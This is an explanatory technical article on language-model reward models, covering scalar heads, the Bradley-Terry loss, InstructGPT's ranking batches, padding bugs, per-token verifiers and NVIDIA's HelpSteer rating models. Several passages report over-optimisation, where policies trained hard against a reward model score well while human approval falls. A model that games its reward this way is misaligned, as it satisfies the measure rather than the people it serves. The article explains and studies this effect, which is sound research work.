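# Architectures of language-model reward models, from scalar heads to pairwise preference models

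## What a reward model does and what it is built from

A reward model is a neural network trained to score or compare a language model's responses to a prompt, in place of a human judge. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Developers use reward models to pick the best of several responses and to train policies to write better ones. Almost all reward models start from a pretrained transformer, the same kind of network as the policy. They differ in what text the transformer takes as input and what it outputs.

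Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first version of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places RLHF beside two other ways of refining a pretrained model: fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems where the final answer can be verified, such as mathematics. Reward models are used mostly where answers can't be verified this way, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer.

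### The case for a learned judge

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the response receives a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Because the policy keeps changing, the responses to be scored are always new, and nobody has labelled them yet.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced this problem when training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to reward all of it directly would be "prohibitively expensive". The researchers instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They fitted a network to the answers and used its output as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of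 the agent's interactions with its environment, and the experiments with real human feedback took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same idea to language models that summarise Reddit posts. They started from a policy fine-tuned on human-written summaries and then worked in three steps:

1. They sampled several summaries of each post and had paid labelers choose the better one of a pair.
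2. They trained a reward model to predict those choices.
3. They trained the policy to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

The steps can repeat, with the improved policy supplying new summaries for the labelers. Most later work follows this version of the RLHF pipeline. The training set took thousands of labeler hours, and the published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. One reinforcement learning run lasted 1 million episodes, each ending with a score for one complete summary. That is about fifteen scores for every comparison in the dataset, more than labelers could have provided at a reasonable price. Human preference data is still expensive. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the textbook, Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, with much of the early batches thrown out.

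### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n responses from the policy, ranks them with the reward model and keeps the top one. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but every prompt requires generating and ranking n responses. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic metric of word overlap with a reference summary. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a substantially lower rate of human approval, than selection by any of the reward models.

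Reinforcement learning moves the cost into training, after which a single response per prompt is enough. The policy does not maximise the reward model's score alone, however. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. The symbol π stands for the probability of the response under the policy in training, and π₀ for its probability under the model from which training began. The second term is a penalty for drift. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In their main runs β was 0.05, so a summary whose log-probability had risen by 20 lost one point of score.

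The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was fitted. Stiennon and colleagues showed why the second purpose matters by training policies against an earlier reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asking labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. This is usually called over-optimisation.

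Best-of-n needs only an ordering of the n responses, but the formula for R needs a number for a single response on its own, which a model that only compares responses does not directly supply.

### Tokens, hidden states and causal attention

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The 6.7-billion-parameter models of Stiennon and colleagues had 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

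Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weighted average of vectors derived from other positions. The weights depend on the vectors themselves, so a pronoun's state can draw heavily on the noun it refers to. In a language model that writes from left to right, attention is causal, meaning that the state at position t can draw only on positions 1 to t. This is because the model is pretrained to predict each next token, and it could copy the answer if it had access to later positions.

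Causal attention makes the last position special. The state at the first token of a response contains no information about the rest of the response, and a state halfway through covers half of it. Only the state at the last token can depend on the entire prompt and the entire response. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the resulting construction. They join prompt and response into one sequence, run the transformer over it, take the last layer's hidden state at the last position and multiply it by a column of learned weights:

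r(x, y) = h_last · w

The small linear layer w is called a scalar head, and a network of this kind, which gives a single score to one response at a time, is called a scalar reward model. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that the last token is often a special end-of-sequence marker, so the head reads from the same token regardless of the response's final word.

The last state can depend on the whole text, but after pretraining it holds whatever helps to predict the next token, which may not include a judgement of the text. Training on human labels changes the transformer's weights along with the head's, so the last state comes to hold information about quality. In models that read two responses in one sequence, causal attention also lets the second response's states depend on the first response, but not the reverse.

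### Comparisons and ratings

Human labels come mainly as ratings or comparisons. Lambert illustrates both with a question about the capital of France. In a rating task, the annotator sees one answer, which names Paris and mentions the Eiffel Tower, and gives it 4 out of 5. In a comparison task, the annotator sees two answers, a bare "Paris" and a longer one with some history, and prefers the longer one. Annotators can also record how strongly they prefer an answer. Those working on early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an 8-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to prefer one answer, while other interfaces offer five points and allow a tie. Before training, most developers reduce these labels to a chosen response and a rejected one, and keep any ratings separately.

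Unlike ratings, comparisons don't require annotators to share a scale. If a strict annotator rates two responses 2 and 1, and a lenient one rates them 5 and 4, both still prefer the first response, although their ratings differ by three points. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning their preferences.

Ratings record how good a response is in absolute terms. Comparisons lose this information, because the better of two bad answers still wins. A regression reward model learns from ratings by minimizing the squared difference between its score and the annotator's rating. Xiao and Zhu warn that inconsistent raters hurt this method, but think it can work well where data are abundant and consistent annotations are cheap.

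Both kinds of label are noisy. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a subset they labelled, so carelessness explains little of the disagreement. A sensible model of comparisons therefore predicts the probability that one response is preferred to the other.

### The Bradley-Terry model

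The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives every item i a positive strength p_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so it is convenient to write each strength as p_i = exp(r_i), where r_i is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i) then gives

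P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

Training looks for the network weights under which the annotators' actual choices are most probable. The probability of many independent choices is a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With the sign flipped, so that smaller is better, each comparison contributes the loss

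L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Some papers write it as log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is the same quantity.

If the chosen response scores 1.7 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 1.3, the win probability is σ(1.3) ≈ 0.79, and the loss is −log 0.79 ≈ 0.24. Had the annotator picked the other response, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.21 and a loss of 1.54. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 1 − P, where P is the probability given to the annotator's choice. In the example, this is 0.21 when the annotator picks the higher-scoring response and 0.79 otherwise, so the pairs that the model gets wrong have more influence on training.

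The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both gives 11.7 and 10.4, but the difference is still 1.3, so the probability and the loss do not change. The same is true for any constant c, since (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. A score of 1.7 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the loss does not make it comparable with a 1.7 on another prompt. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. Changing the spread of the scores does affect the probability, since doubling both scores would double the difference to 2.6 and raise the probability to 0.93.

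Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the formula's probabilities of A beating B and of B beating A always sum to one, a property called antisymmetry. Any model that subtracts one score from another has this property automatically, but a network that takes in both responses at once and outputs a probability may not.

The model also makes its prediction for one pair depend on its scores for other pairs. If A leads B by 1.3 and B leads C by 1.3, then A leads C by 2.6, and the model must predict that A wins 93% of the time, whatever annotators say about A and C. No set of scores can produce an intransitive preference, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These constraints are assumptions about human judgement built into the design before any training, and several later designs are meant to relax them.

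### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the model picks the response marked as better. A scalar reward model picks a response by giving it the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark on this measure. Earlier work had tested reward models on held-out human comparisons, where disagreement between annotators limited accuracy to roughly 60 to 70%. RewardBench instead favours pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug or a false statement. Its main dataset has 2,985 items in four categories, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

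| Category | Comparisons | Typical contrast between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer against a much weaker model's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers of similar quality, or a good-looking answer to a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a useful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code against code with a bug, or a right solution to a maths problem against a wrong one |

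The categories differ in difficulty. Among the twenty best open models in the paper, accuracy ranged from 81.6% to 99.4% on Chat and from 47.1% to 76.8% on Chat Hard, so some of them did worse than random guessing on the harder pairs. An overall score can hide these differences. The published overall scores also include a fifth section of older preference test sets at half weight, so two scores labelled "RewardBench" do not always average the same sections.

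Researchers report results on RewardBench (2024) for many of the designs in this field. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), requires a model to pick the one correct response among four, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model scores the preferred response higher, but ignores the size of the gap. A model that scores a pair 1.7 and 0.4 gets the same credit as one that scores it 0.41 and 0.40, although the two would give a policy very different training signals. Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the reward model approximates what people want, and accuracy approximates how useful the reward model will be.

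### What separates the designs

Reward models built on the same pretrained transformer can differ in their inputs and outputs. A scalar reward model takes the prompt and one response. A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and two responses together, so attention can compare the responses detail by detail. Other designs add search results or the output of a program to the input. The model's output may be a score with no fixed zero, a predicted rating, a probability that one response beats another, or a vector for each response, from which a formula computes such probabilities.

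These choices determine how many passes through the network are needed to rank n responses. A model that processes each response separately needs n passes, whether it outputs a score or a vector. A model that processes responses in pairs needs n(n − 1)/2 passes to cover every pair, and twice that if it processes each pair in both orders to cancel any effect of position. For 16 responses the counts are 16, 120 and 240, and each pass over a pair covers a longer text. A knockout tournament would find a winner in 15 comparisons, but it leaves most of the responses unranked, and if the preferences contain a cycle, the winner can depend on how the responses are paired.

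## OpenAI's reward models from GPT-2 to InstructGPT and the scalar head

The scalar reward model took its present form in three papers from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built their reward model on GPT-2 and used it to train policies that continued stories in a given style or summarised articles. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used larger, GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds, producing the models known as InstructGPT.

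### Replacing the output layer

A language model's last layer, called the output layer or unembedding layer, turns the hidden state at each position into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. These logits determine the probabilities of the next token. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used has 774 million parameters, hidden states of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its output layer therefore has 50,257 rows of 1,280 weights, or about 64 million weights.

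To make a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues replaced this layer with a scalar head, which amounts to a table with one row:

r(x, y) = w · h_T + b

Here h_T is the hidden state at the final token T, w is the row of weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The row has 1,280 weights for GPT-2, 2,048 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues, and 4,096 for their 6.7-billion-parameter model. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the head accounts for fewer than one parameter in a million, so nearly all the computation that produces the score happens in the transformer.

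The head starts from random values. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarisation pipeline with open models and checked details such as this initialisation against OpenAI's code. The code draws the head's weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the width of the hidden state. Wider models therefore get smaller weights, which keeps the initial scores at a similar size. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best, because both the head's starting values and the order of the data affected the results.

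Ziegler and colleagues also tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, with a separate head for each. This would have saved a forward pass, and they hoped that training the policy would also help the reward model. They couldn't make it work because they had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model but 2 million episodes for the policy. Maintaining the reward model's performance would have taken many passes over the same labels, causing overfitting. Since then, the two have usually been separate networks, so an RLHF run has to hold both in memory.

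| | Reward model size | Starting network | Labelers' task | Convention for scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million | Pretrained language model | Pick the best of 4 responses | Mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Model fine-tuned on summaries | Pick the better of 2 | Reference summaries average 0 |
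| Ouyang and colleagues | 6 billion | Model fine-tuned on demonstrations | Rank 4 to 9 | Labelers' demonstrations average 0 |

Ziegler and colleagues needed a slightly more general loss than Bradley-Terry because their labelers chose among four options. They set the probability that option k is the best to exp(r_k) divided by the sum of exp(r_i) over all four options, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two options. Showing four options at once spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more responses. They had earlier asked for ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped these, partly because labelers' standards drifted as the policy changed.

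### The zero point, the scale and the sign

The bias b is added to both scores, so it cancels in the loss and the comparisons don't train it. After training, Ouyang and colleagues set b so that responses written by their labelers had an average score of 0.

Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the reward model's scores to variance 1. In their online experiments, they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time starting from the original language model with a new random head. Two reward models can rank responses identically while one spreads its scores twice as widely. Switching to the wider one mid-run would double the reward differences but leave the KL penalty unchanged, so the policy would suddenly tend to drift further from the original language model. Rescaling every new model to the same variance avoids most of this.

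Every part of the code must also use the same sign convention for the score. A bug in the code of Ziegler and colleagues once flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the flipped penalty still kept the policy close to natural language. Labelers were instructed to give very low marks to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

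### InstructGPT's ranking batches

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses for each of about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine, so the dataset would contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

The reward model overfitted within one epoch (one full pass over the data) when the researchers first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. The 36 comparisons from one ranking are far from independent, since the 8 between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28 if there are no ties. Each response also appears in 8 comparisons, which shuffling scatters through the dataset, so training may update the model's weights on the same response 8 separate times. Reward models of this kind tend to overfit after one epoch, and shuffling had much the same effect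 as training for several.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore kept all the comparisons for a prompt together as one batch element, with the loss

L = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] · Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. Dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight. Otherwise a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

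A little calculus shows what happens to a single response under this loss. The derivative with respect to its score r_i is

∂L/∂r_i = (predicted wins of i − actual wins of i) / (K(K − 1)/2)

where the predicted wins are the sum of the model's probabilities that i beats each of the others. Suppose that nine responses all start with the same score. The model then predicts four wins for each. The top-ranked response actually has eight, so training pushes its score up with a force of 4/36. The bottom response has none and gets an equal push down, while the one in the middle has exactly four and stays where it is. All eight comparisons involving a response thus combine into one adjustment, where shuffling would have spread them over up to eight.

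Keeping the comparisons together also saves computation. The network processes each of the nine responses once, and subtracting the scores gives the 36 differences. Processing the 36 comparisons separately would take 72 passes, two for each. (Ouyang and colleagues count one pass per comparison, which gives 36.) The saving depends on the scalar design, which gives a response the same score whichever response it is compared with. The researchers report that grouping the comparisons removed the overfitting and gave much better validation accuracy.

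All the reward models in the paper have 6 billion parameters, although the largest policy has 175 billion. A small reward model saves a lot of computation, and training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. The instability also made a reward model of that size less suitable as the starting point for PPO's value function, a network that predicts partway through a response what reward the finished text will get. Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs from the reward model's weights. The small reward model was still good enough to be useful, since labelers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had found that larger reward models are modestly more accurate. Between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, each doubling of the model's size raised validation accuracy by about 1.8%, and each doubling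 of the data raised it by about 1.1%.

### Which token the head reads

Computing r(x, y) requires finding the last token of the text. This is a common source of bugs because graphics processors handle texts in batches of equal length, and shorter texts need filler, called padding tokens. Stiennon and colleagues put the padding at the start, so the last real token is always in the last position. Huang and colleagues put it at the end when they trained their reward models, padding each prompt and response to 638 tokens, and then had to search for the last real token.

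Lambert's textbook includes code for sequences with padding at the end. The code counts the real tokens in each sequence and reads the hidden state at the position equal to that count. With six real tokens followed by four padding tokens, it reads position 6, which is the last real token. If the padding comes first, the same code still reads position 6, but the real tokens now occupy positions 5 to 10, so this is only the second of them. Because attention is causal, the score then depends only on the first two tokens of the prompt and not on the response.

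Huang and colleagues instead read the score at the token just before the first padding token. This fails if the end-of-sequence marker doubles as the padding token, a common shortcut, because the first "padding" token is then the marker itself and the score is read at the last word or punctuation mark. In one example they print, a summary that ends with "leave me alone?", their reward model gives 0.65 at the end marker, 0.24 at the question mark and −1.83 at "alone", and the first few words all score below −4. In every response they examined, the scores at earlier tokens were almost always negative. The loss uses only the score at the end, so these earlier scores don't measure the quality of the words.

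The shortcut harms the policy too. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding tokens, so if the end marker counts as padding, the policy never learns to write it and often continues to the length limit. The response then has no end marker for the reward model to read from. Huang and colleagues do not use the reward model's score for such a response in PPO. Ziegler and colleagues similarly gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary without a line break where they wanted to cut it off.

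Chat models complicate this further because different model families use different chat templates, the markers and line breaks that show a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Huang and colleagues suspect that the choice of end marker matters little as long as every response ends with one. The marker does have to be the same in training and in use. If a program omits it, adds a line break after it, or appends the opening of the next turn, the head receives a kind of hidden state it wasn't trained on. The program still runs because the head turns any vector into a number, so the only symptom may be a reward model that performs worse than it should.

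### A score after every token

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), also at OpenAI, made the intermediate scores meaningful by training them. They wanted to pick correct solutions to grade-school maths problems from many attempts. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, to write solutions, then sampled 100 for each of about 7,500 training problems. They labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict this label after every token of the solution.

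Their scalar head has only two new parameters. They kept the output layer, reserved one token in the vocabulary that has no other use, and computed the score at position t from that token's logit z_t:

v_t = g · z_t + c

The gain g scales the logit, and the bias c shifts it. Since the logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state, z_t = u · h_t, where u is the reserved token's row in the output layer, the score equals (g·u) · h_t + c. This is a linear head whose weights come from a row of the output layer. Cobbe and colleagues kept the other rows because they also continued training the verifier to predict the next token of solutions. In their tests, the combined objective was strictly better than training on correctness alone.

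Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, the verifier's score can be compared between problems, because it estimates the probability that a solution with a given beginning will end in the right answer. Training minimises the squared error between the score at each token and a target, which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. The best possible score is therefore the average target among solutions that begin the same way. If 30 sampled solutions begin with the same sentence and 12 of them are correct, the ideal score at the end of that sentence is 0.4. The score is also a value function in the same sense as PPO's.

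Cobbe and colleagues compared this per-token verifier with one that gives a single score after the whole solution. The per-token verifier learned more slowly, since judging an unfinished solution is harder, but it ended up more accurate and was still improving late in training, when the single-score verifier had begun to overfit. They suggest that the extra predictions push the model to follow the reasoning and make it less likely to memorise final answers. However, the single-score verifier became about as accurate when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Much of the benefit of scoring every token may therefore be protection against overfitting.

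The per-token scores also show where in a solution the verifier's confidence changes. In one of the examples, which Cobbe and colleagues say they cherry-picked, a solution starts well and then claims that someone spent $64 when the correct sum was $88, and the verifier's confidence falls as the solution goes on. The labels are a weakness because a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning is still labeled 1 at every token. Process reward models, which came later, use a separate label for each reasoning step.

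Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter verifier gave slightly better results than taking a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Performance rose with the number of solutions up to about 400 and then declined, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. According to Lambert, later models of this type, usually called outcome reward models, dropped the next-token objective, and open-source RLHF tools support them less well than the standard design.

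### One pass per response, for many uses

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so adding a response to the pool doesn't require rescoring the others. Its numerical output can also be used for more than comparing responses. Ouyang and colleagues used their model's scores as the reward in PPO, to decide which supervised model to keep, and to select training checkpoints for their baselines. To find a good prompt for GPT-3, two of the researchers each spent an hour writing an introductory text, and the team chose the one that led GPT-3 to the higher reward model score.

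Newer training algorithms use the scores in the same way. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, train policies with RLOO, which samples a group of K responses to a prompt and compares each score with the average of the others:

A_j = r_j − (sum of the other K − 1 scores) / (K − 1)

Training then makes responses with a positive A_j more likely and the rest less likely. If four responses score 1.7, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2, the first has A = 1.7 − 1.1/3 ≈ 1.33, which is its score minus the mean of the other three. The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores cancels in this subtraction, but the spread of the scores still affects the size of A_j.

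### What a single score leaves out

The missing zero point is a limitation when scores are used for anything other than comparing responses to the same prompt. *PersRM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models for individual users, describes a scalar model's output as an absolute quality rating, but training on comparisons does not justify that reading. A developer who wants to show users only responses that score above a threshold can't rely on the same threshold for a poem and a tax question. Setting the average score of the demonstrations to 0 does not solve this, since it shifts the scores on all prompts by the same amount. InstructGPT's ranking batches do not help either, because they never compare responses to different prompts.

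Researchers still compare rewards for summaries of different posts. Stiennon and colleagues removed reference summaries of the wrong length from their data, and later used their reward model to check that the removed summaries were worse than the ones they kept. The removed summaries scored more than 0.5 lower on average, which the researchers interpreted as being about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred, since exp(0.5) ≈ 1.6. But the removed and kept summaries belong to different posts, and the loss does not guarantee that rewards for different posts share a zero point. Averaging over thousands of posts probably evens out most of the differences, so the conclusion may well be right. Models that predict ratings avoid this problem because the ratings fix their zero point.

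A second limitation is that scores place all responses on one scale, so they cannot represent intransitive preferences, which form a cycle. A group can have such a cycle even if each person in it is consistent. If one labeler ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best fit a Bradley-Terry model can find for these labels gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although two-thirds of the labelers agree on each one. Ziegler and colleagues saw how such disagreements might arise, because their labelers often had to choose between summaries with different faults and weigh accuracy against coverage or grammar. Collecting rankings, as Ouyang and colleagues did, hides any cycles in a single labeler's preferences, because a labeler who puts nine responses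 in order cannot record a cycle even if separate pairwise questions would have revealed one.

The third limitation is that the model scores each response without seeing the alternative. If two solutions differ in a single digit, a person can look straight at that digit, whereas a scalar model has to capture the difference in two independently computed scores. This can matter less than the example suggests. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits, and their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It did much worse when the improvement made a summary shorter, scoring the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred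 it 76.4% of the time. This bias towards length could just as well come from the training data as from scoring responses separately. These results are for short summaries and may not carry over to long answers or code, where a decisive difference can be hard to detect among pages of similar text.

### Still the default

Lambert's 2026 textbook describes "the default reward model architecture" as a linear head on the hidden state of the last real token, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, usually for one epoch. Single-epoch training also goes back to OpenAI's early papers. Ziegler and colleagues stopped after one epoch to avoid overfitting their small dataset, and Stiennon and colleagues also trained for one. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training reward models with yes-or-no judgements, reports training scalar models for one epoch to avoid overfitting and generative reward models, which give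 their verdict as text, for three.

Huang, Xia and colleagues likewise treat the scalar reward model as the "vanilla" baseline. Their own method, R2M, is meant to reduce over-optimisation. During policy training, R2M feeds the policy's hidden states for each response into the reward model through a small attention layer. The result is a second version of the last token's hidden state, and R2M mixes the two:

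h_final = (1 − ω) · h_policy + ω · h_T

The weight ω starts at 1, so the model at first scores responses as usual. The weight then declines to a fixed minimum, so information from the policy counts for more as training goes on. A linear head still turns h_final into one number. After each policy update, R2M also trains the head and the attention layer, leaving the rest of the reward model frozen. The loss includes a Bradley-Terry term, applied to the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group.

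Huang, Xia and colleagues report that R2M achieved gains of 5.2 to 8.0% in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, and 6.3% on Reddit summaries, compared with RLOO and an unmodified reward model. However, the updates use no new human labels. The reward model's own scores determine which response in a pair counts as better, so if it ranks them wrongly, the Bradley-Terry part of the loss reinforces the mistake. R2M also depends more on the policy than a scalar model does, because scoring a response requires the policy's hidden states as well as the text.

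## NVIDIA's HelpSteer models and the prediction of absolute ratings

Because a regression reward model learns from ratings, its scores have the same scale and zero point as the annotators' ratings. The best-documented models of this kind are NVIDIA's, which were trained on its HelpSteer datasets.

Comparison labels record which response won but not why, and a model trained on them may simply learn to reward length, because longer responses tend to win. To address this, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall quality of the response. Correctness covers errors and missing information, and coherence covers clarity and self-consistency. Complexity runs from language a child could follow to that of an expert, and verbosity runs from terse to long-winded, so a 4 on either of these is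 not better than a 0. The dataset contains 37,120 rated responses to 10,459 prompts.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept the five scales but spent more effort on each response. About 1,000 annotators rated 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts, with at least three annotators rating each response. Their guidelines illustrate how the scales differ with a prompt that contains a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it includes any religious comments, yes or no.

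| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both answers are correct, but the second is wordier than the question requires and loses a point for helpfulness.

### Five outputs and a squared error

The network is a transformer with a linear head on the final token, as in OpenAI's models, except that the head has five rows instead of one:

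â = W · h_T + b

Here â is a list of five predicted ratings. Training minimises the mean squared difference from the annotators' ratings a:

L = (1/5) · Σ (â_k − a_k)²

Suppose there are only two attributes, and annotators gave a response 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. If the model predicts 3.6 and 1.5, the errors are 0.6 and −0.5, and the loss is (0.36 + 0.25)/2 = 0.305. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two predictions are 0.6 and −0.5, so a training step lowers the predicted helpfulness and raises the predicted verbosity. Both derivatives are zero when the predictions reach 3 and 2. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such minimum for a single labelled pair, because raising the preferred response's score relative to the other's always reduces the loss.

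The HelpSteer models are based on SteerLM, a method that originally used a language model to predict attribute values. Wang and colleagues replaced this approach with a regression head, which they found worked better.

Ranking responses or training a policy requires one number, so the developer takes a weighted sum of the five outputs. For their 70-billion-parameter model, the HelpSteer2 researchers used

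R = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence + 0.55 · complexity − 0.4 · verbosity

The weighted sum of the ratings in the table is 7.6 for "No" and 6.7 for the full sentence. For policy training they dropped the last two terms, which changes the second score to 6.95. Since the head and the sum are both linear, R = w · (W · h_T + b) is a linear function of the hidden state. The five rows of W can therefore be merged into one after training, and the model then takes the same compute to run as any other scalar reward model. Keeping the rows separate lets a developer change the weights later without retraining.

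Wang and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on RewardBench, the benchmark they also used to report their results. Five weights can't overfit 2,985 pairs by much, but the scores are not fully independent of the tuning. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, chose weights on a separate validation set instead. They trained both regression models on HelpSteer2 and Bradley-Terry models, starting from the same 40 chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters. The starting model mattered a great deal for both types. The best ones, often from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families, beat Llama 3 models of similar size by up to about 14%.

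### What absolute ratings add

The zero point of a Bradley-Terry model's scores can vary from prompt to prompt. Training with squared error prevents this, because adding a constant to all the predictions for a prompt changes their distance from the ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that a response their model scores 4 is better than one it scores 2, even if the two answer different prompts.

This is true only if annotators apply the same standard everywhere, and the standard depends on the prompt. A one-word answer and a long essay on a difficult question can both earn a 4 for helpfulness, so the scores compare how well each response serves its own prompt. Comparability across prompts also matters less for algorithms such as RLOO, which cancel any offset shared by the responses to a prompt.

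Fixed scales also make a threshold meaningful. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a helpfulness of 3 describes a mostly helpful response with some room for improvement, while a 2 describes one that misses the user's overall goal in some way. A developer could decide to show users only responses with a predicted helpfulness of at least 3, whether the prompt asks for a poem or tax advice. However, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average rating. If the model can't distinguish between two equally common groups of responses, one that annotators rated 4 and another they rated 1, its best prediction for all of them is 2.5. A score just below the threshold can therefore mean either a mediocre response or an uncertain prediction.

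A third advantage is that the loss needs only one response per prompt, so developers can rate existing conversations without generating alternatives. SteerLM, for example, uses a regression model to label a collection of responses with attribute values, and trains a policy to write responses that match the values it receives alongside the prompt. When Wang and colleagues increased the requested verbosity, the mean response length rose from 422 to 1,125 characters.

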